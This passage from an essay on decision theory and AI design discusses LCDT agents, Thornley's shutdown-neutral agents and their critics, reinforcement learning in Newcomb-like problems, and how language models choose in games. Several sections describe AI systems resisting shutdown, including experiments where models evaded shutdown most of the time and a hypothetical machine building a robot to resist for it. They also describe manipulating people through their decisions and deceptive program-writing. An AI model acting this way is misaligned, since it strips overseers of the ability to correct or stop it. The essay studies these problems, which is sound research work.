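LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. The post acknowledges that an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, since it expects the request to make no difference. If a person rates its answers, it has no reason to prefer one answer to another. The post's two authors therefore want to use it mainly for imitation. They would most like it to imitate an imaginary person who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. The agent only has to match its output to its prediction of hers, and it doesn't need to influence her.

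A commenter objected that an LCDT agent must believe absurd things. Suppose it is deciding whether to burn a kite that a man is flying. The agent expects him to steer the kite left or right, or perhaps to wave his arms in anger. It can predict that fire will destroy the kite, but it can't let this change its prediction of what the man will do. It might then be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that he is still flying it.

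One of LCDT's authors was willing to accept this, because the agent keeps an accurate model for learning and cuts the arrows only when deciding. It knows that it can influence people but doesn't use that knowledge to choose. Schwarz's robot relies on a similar fiction about its own commands, but LCDT leaves out influence that the agent really has.

The objector gave two examples of how this could go wrong. An LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output anyway. It would also do any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain, provided the harm came about through those people's own decisions. The author replied that the agent would do these things in training too, where the designer could see and correct them. But to correct the agent, she must find a version that behaves well, and the objector doubted that she could for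 most tasks.

Commenters also found ways around the restriction. If the agent swaps the wires behind two buttons, it changes what a person's choice does without changing the choice. The other author, who hadn't considered this case, thought the agent would at least have no reason to hide the swap. The restriction also depends on the agent recognizing other agents as agents. If it models a person as a mass of nerve cells, the model contains no decision for the agent to cut off, and the agent can manipulate her like any other mechanism.

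The LCDT proposal has an answer to the worry that the agent would rewrite itself to escape the restriction. Changing its own code would matter only through its later decisions, and LCDT also cuts the arrows leading to those, so the agent sees no reason to change itself. It likewise sees no reason to protect itself, so it would not resist someone else who replaced LCDT with something more dangerous.

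The author who accepted the absurd beliefs took one objection more seriously. To imitate a group of people accurately, the agent may have to run an internal process that makes decisions as they do. It would then believe that it couldn't affect those parts of its own calculation, and might manage them badly. He granted that imitating an agent efficiently may require creating one.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

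The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes leaving out only the effect an act has on when the machine's operators shut it down. Most goals give a machine some reason to keep running, since it can usually achieve more if it does. Thornley wants a machine that will let its operators shut it down even if they have failed to give it the right goals.

He suggests training it to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life ends when the operators send a shutdown signal. On his definition, a machine prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A paperclip-making machine trained this way would always choose a long life with five paperclips over an equally long life with four. But it would choose at random between either of those and a short life with one paperclip.

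These preferences are incomplete. If the machine valued the short life exactly as much as the long life with four paperclips, it would have to prefer the long life with five to the short life, but it doesn't. People can have incomplete preferences too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and plain mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Unlike most people, Thornley's machine wouldn't prefer a longer life for any number of paperclips.

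He argues that a competent machine with such preferences will also be neutral, meaning it won't give anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. Suppose its operators are about to shut it down. If it lets them, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of continuing and making 3 in all. If it resists, it spends a paperclip's worth of effort, but the chance of stopping early falls to 10%.

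| | Stops early | Continues | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resists | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

A machine that maximizes expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral one compares its options separately for each possible length of its life. At every length, it makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown, so it doesn't resist.

This machine acts as you might if you were certain that you couldn't affect when you would die. You would still save for old age, but you wouldn't pay for a medicine whose only benefit was a longer life. Almost nobody would adopt that outlook, so the self-adoption requirement excludes the design.

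### What neutrality costs

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in grid worlds, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. Suppose an agent can earn 1 in each of two rounds, but only half as much in the second if it repeats the length it chose in the first. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5. The agent can't remember its first choice, so it can't deliberately switch, but it can earn an average of 1.75 by choosing each length with probability 1/2. The agents learned to choose lengths at random and to collect coins efficiently within each length.

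Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to language models. They also gave four language models a new kind of problem, in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. They found that models trained with the method did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain from it. So the training carried over to problems the models hadn't practised, but the smaller effects leave a lot of room for failure, and it is hard to know how far results from question-and-answer tests apply to a machine acting on its own.

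Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents perform badly. The researchers measure an agent's usefulness by comparing the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length:

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected in a life of length l ÷ most coins possible in that length), summed over every l

Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life, or press a button that lengthens its life and collect 100. If it chooses each length half the time and collects every coin available in each, its usefulness is 1, the highest possible score, but it averages only 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would press the button every time. The loss grows without limit as the long life offers more coins. Thorstad compares this neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he would rather have kept the money whether or not he goes to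 jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize this difference between their measure and ordinary usefulness. Thornley also doesn't expect a machine in the real world to choose at random how long to run, because every option there leaves some chance of each length. But a neutral machine can still be less useful to its user, as one of his examples shows. A machine can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it keeps running, it will earn another $100 either way. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. A neutral machine steals, because theft earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

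Thornley replies that any machine with imperfect goals will sometimes do things we dislike, and that this one will at least let its operators shut it down and retrain it. If they teach it to count theft as a loss, it will choose honest work. This reply is good if the first mistake is a stolen dollar, but much weaker if that mistake does irreversible damage.

The drawback is also limited, since a neutral robot will still keep out of traffic. A car that wrecks the robot doesn't send a shutdown signal, so the robot's life counts as the same length but is less productive, which the robot prefers to avoid.

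### Would such an agent stay as its designer made it?

Incomplete preferences seem to leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone who has mint ice cream with chips might swap it for pistachio and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. She had no preference against either swap, but she likes plain mint less than what she started with. A machine that foresaw such trades might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself, and might then start to prefer longer lives.

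Thornley argues that a built agent can protect itself by resolute choice. The agent would refuse plain mint because it had earlier given up mint with chips. Philosophers dispute whether this is rational, but Thornley holds that a designer only needs to know whether a machine can choose this way.

Binding is a harder problem for neutral machines. In Thornley's example, a coin toss will decide whether a machine has the chance to earn an extra $3 late in its life. Before the toss, the machine can build a second robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if it gets that chance. Building the robot leaves the average earnings of a short life at $2 but raises those of a long life from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of the long lives now include the extra $3. The machine builds the robot because this makes long lives better on average, and it never pays to change the length of its life. After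 the toss, the machine wouldn't pay to resist shutdown itself, but the robot will resist for it if the extra $3 is available.

Thornley answers that building the robot will cost something. If it costs $1, the machine earns less in both short and long lives, so it won't build one. But if the machine gives both lengths equal weight, it will still build a robot that costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley also expects the machine to use the cheapest method without spending anything on concealment, so the operators will probably notice. His case therefore depends partly on the cost of commitments, which a designer can influence but not fully control.

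### Does a designer need to pay this price?

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it expects to do better by continuing. Thorstad replies that a machine that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks it to, just as his dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that continuing could do harm, and a machine that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to respect it. Thornley designed his proposal for machines that don't care about harm or people's wishes, so the dispute is partly about how badly their training could go wrong.

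The experiments that Thorstad discusses don't settle the matter. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% and 2% in two of those three, but only to 72% in the third. Researchers at DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer instructions on how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reasonably says that one unusual task is weak evidence about how machines would behave when they could cause a catastrophe, but it is also weak evidence that they would be safe.

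A designer could instead build a machine that tries to satisfy her preferences but is less certain than she is about what they are, so it treats her instruction to stop as information about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown in this way. Each of the machine's acts includes a 1 or a 0 for whether it shuts down, and the person communicates which value she wants along with her preferences among acts. The machine shares her goals in a sense, although she would gain nothing by becoming uncertain about them herself. This design avoids the indifference to living longer that makes neutral machines reckless, but it depends on the machine really aiming at her preferences, and Thornley fears designers will fail to achieve that.

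### The machine's own interests

If a machine had the moral standing of a human being, its interests would count as well as its designer's. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that such a machine should be able to examine and reject the values its designer gave it. They imagine a conscious probe that wants nothing more than to fly into the Sun for the sake of science. The probe would die happily, but they think that making it so willing to die would fail to respect its moral standing.

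In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), Steve Petersen argues that it can be permissible to build a person who loves doing laundry. She wouldn't be a slave, he argues, because nobody would force her to do anything she didn't want to do. She also couldn't complain that her maker should have given her other desires, because then someone else would have existed instead of her. And nobody chooses the desires they start with, whether those come from evolution or from an engineer.

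Petersen's last point is right about where desires come from, but it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel and Garza, who care about what a person can do with her desires afterward. People can reconsider their upbringing. An LCDT agent might come to dislike its work, but it would see no point in telling anyone, because it reasons as if nothing it said could change their minds. Building a mowing robot this way is harmless, but it would be a serious thing to do to a machine with human-like standing.

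## Can training produce an algorithm that its designer would not choose act by act?

A designer can install a one-boxing program only if she knows how to write it. Engineers now build many machines by reinforcement learning instead. The machine tries different acts, receives a reward after each one, and learns to repeat the acts that brought the most reward. Its designer chooses the rewards and the learning method, but she doesn't directly choose the resulting policy.

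Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend on what the learner does, not on what it was likely to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. One of its examples is a driverless car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so comparing the days may show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the slower journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, people cut in front of them. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily comparison was accurate, but it didn't show what would happen under a policy of always driving carefully.

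### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners. Such a learner keeps an estimate of what each act earns in each situation and usually takes the act with the highest estimate. It also explores by sometimes trying another act to improve its estimates.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the learner's policy, including the probability of each act, and fills box B with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing. They use rewards of 10 and 5 for the two boxes, but the reasoning is the same with the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000. A learner whose policy is always to one-box earns $1,000,000, but a single exploratory two-box act would earn it $1,001,000. The table gives the averages for a learner that explores 1% of the time.

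| Learner's usual act | Chance that box B is full | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-box | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in both rows. Once the learner's estimates are accurate enough to show this, it will switch from one-boxing, which earns about $990,000 a round, to two-boxing, which earns about $11,000.

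A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner is following that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the policy it converges to is ratifiable in every situation the learner meets infinitely often. The proof assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an act it estimates to be best or nearly best, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The second assumption holds for several common methods if the learner keeps trying every act, adjusts its estimates at suitable rates, and faces an environment where a small change in policy has only a small effect. If such a learner settled on a policy with an inferior act, it would eventually estimate that another act was better and abandon that policy.

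The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner's policy will converge. In the Damascus problem, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to stay half the time and flee half the time. But a learner that takes the act it ranks highest, apart from increasingly rare experiments, never mixes the two evenly, so its policy never converges.

In Newcomb's problem, failing to settle on one act could even help a learner. Suppose the learner in the table has just switched to two-boxing. Box B is now usually empty, so the learner's estimate for two-boxing falls. Its estimate for one-boxing, which it now rarely tries, is still about $990,000, so it may soon switch back. Bell and colleagues' results on how often such learners take each act rule out a policy that converges to one-boxing, but not a learner that takes one box nearly all the time.

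This way of training imposes something close to the free-choice requirement, because a causal theorist who knew her own policy would also treat the contents of the box as fixed. But the two differ if the predictor foresees the act itself with 99% accuracy, whatever the policy. One-boxing then earns far more on average, so the learner comes to one-box, which a causal theorist's free-choice requirement forbids. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose its acts almost at random while anyone with its code can work out the probabilities.

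The theorem also doesn't account for situations that stop arising. A shop's pricing program that learns from experience will learn not to start a price war when a rival opens. But if the program is set from the start to respond with a price war, and every rival stays out, it will never have the experience that would teach it not to.

### Training methods that escape the result

A learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing. Bell and colleagues show that its policy must then meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. A policy with just one act meets this condition whether that act is good or bad, so the designer has to make sure the learner starts with the right habit.

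She could instead use a method that assigns values to whole policies. It would run a one-boxing program for many rounds, then a two-boxing program, and keep the first because it averages $1,000,000 per round and the second only $1,000. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind converge to the best policy among those they consider. But there can be far too many policies to try. A machine with 20 yes-or-no sensors and two acts has 2^1,048,576 deterministic policies, so a practical method would have to predict how well untried ones would do.

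Bell and colleagues left open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly and which developers often use to train language models. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how the method estimates the effect of a change. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, its average reward is

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The expected reward grows by $999,000 as p, the probability of one-boxing, rises from 0 to 1, so a method that followed the true slope would learn to one-box. But the usual methods only compare the rewards of acts sampled from the current policy. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more at every value of p, so these methods push the learner toward two-boxing.

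An experiment published online in 2026 applied this kind of pressure to Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers had it play a twins' prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. They collected 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

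Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15 = 0.47 points. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it averages 12 × 2/15 = 1.6 points. Training therefore makes defection more likely, although each answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. This agrees with what Bell and colleagues observed: in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves.

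The training also made the model 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The model answered that cooperating with a twin is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterward. The researchers warn that they chose a very simple setting where the effect would be easy to observe, and that ordinary training might have a much weaker effect.

Retraining a machine after other people have responded to it doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that repeatedly adapt to the environment their last policy produced. Under certain assumptions, the learner converges to a stable policy, meaning one that is best for the environment it produces. Always two-boxing is stable because it is the best response to an empty box. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for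 Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that stable policies can be suboptimal and looks for a way to reach the best one.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tried an agent that can leave some hypotheses about its environment without probabilities. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case earnings across these hypotheses. They report that it finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. But they tested it only on simple problems and gave it a model of the type of environment it was in, so it isn't clear that such an agent could discover for itself that someone was reading its policy.

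A designer can also change who gives the rewards. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. The agent's decision theory and the overseer's then both matter. Suppose the overseer scores the acts in Newcomb's problem without looking in the box. If she follows EDT, she will score one-boxing higher, and an agent that only maximizes its score will one-box. If she follows CDT, she will score two-boxing higher. So a causal theorist who wants a one-boxing machine shouldn't use CDT to score its acts.

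### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models learn from human writing as well as from rewards, so they may pick up views about decision theory that nobody set out to teach them. In 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors published DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that it has 537 questions. 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, for example by working out what a theory recommends, and 130 measure which answers the model itself favours. Random guessing would get 40% of the reasoning questions right.

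The 2024 study found that models that reasoned better about these problems were more likely to favour one-boxing, as were models that did better on general tests. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found a similar trend when it evaluated its Claude Opus 4.7 model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation that, according to DTBench's creators, replicated the finding.

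In a recent analysis by DTBench's creators, the correlation between skill on the benchmark and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.8 across all models, 0.97 for Anthropic's and 0.55 for OpenAI's. They don't know why. Models may have learned from online forums where one-boxing is popular, or capable models may find the arguments for it more convincing. Training can also push the other way. In the Kimi experiment, it moved 24 of the model's 130 answers about its own views from EDT to CDT, and only 2 from CDT to EDT.

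Few of the questions on DTBench distinguish EDT from FDT or UDT, so a model that gives EDT's answers need not accept EDT. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, both named FDT 100 times out of 100.

However, such answers may not reflect a consistent theory. In an informal test in early 2026, seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked what they would do if the possible $1 million prize were only $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a one-boxing machine would average about $991 and a two-boxing machine about $1,010, so a designer would choose the two-boxing machine. Only two models switched to two-boxing. Grok 4 calculated roughly these averages and still chose one box. Wording can also affect the answer. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but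 only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

### How language models choose in games

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem may be a poor guide to its actual choices. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked for each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

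When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose largely at random.

Nearly all of the models' written reasoning was about getting the most for themselves, and the welfare of both players rarely came up, which suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as outside its control, as a causal theorist would. Other models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did.

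Kundu and colleagues turned this second kind of reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. Let u(x, y) be a player's payoff when she plays x and the other player plays y. Suppose both now play s, and one considers switching to t. She assumes that the other player will switch too with probability b and otherwise stay with s. Then s is an equilibrium if, for every alternative t,

u(s, s) ≥ b × u(t, t) + (1 − b) × u(t, s)

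When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which is also what ratifiability requires when the other player has the same policy. When b is 1, the players must use the best strategy that both could follow, which is the one a designer would load onto two identical machines. In Rose and Bill's cap game, switching from defection to cooperation changes a player's expected payoff by b × 2 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 3b − 1, so mutual defection is an equilibrium only if b is at most 1/3. Similarly, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if b is at least 1/3.

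But the models didn't check whether a score was good evidence about the other player's choice. The type of test behind the score made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. Three models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A designer who relied on this cooperation would therefore have to worry about opponents who merely claim to be similar.

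Few studies test both choices and stated views in the same model, so it is hard to say how closely the two match. Kimi K2.6 was fairly consistent before its retraining, since it cooperated with very similar players and didn't call cooperation with a twin irrational. GPT-5.6 Sol always named FDT while GPT 5.4 mini always defected, but these are different models. The games used imaginary payoffs, so even the choices models made in them may not predict what a model would do with its user's money.

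### Language models that write programs

A language model can also act as the designer by writing a program to play a game on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether models understand such programs. The models read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

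The researchers then had copies of an earlier Kimi model write programs for ten matches in a row. Each program could read its opponent's code during the match, and before writing its next program, each copy could read the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some copies only to maximize their payoffs, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it would help. The last group wrote programs with feints and tried to exploit its opponents most often, but did not do much better than they did.

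The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies didn't reach a cooperative equilibrium. A language model has the advantage that it can write a complete conditional rule before the match instead of learning each act from its reward. But each model in these matches could replace its program before the next one, so its commitments never lasted longer than ten rounds.
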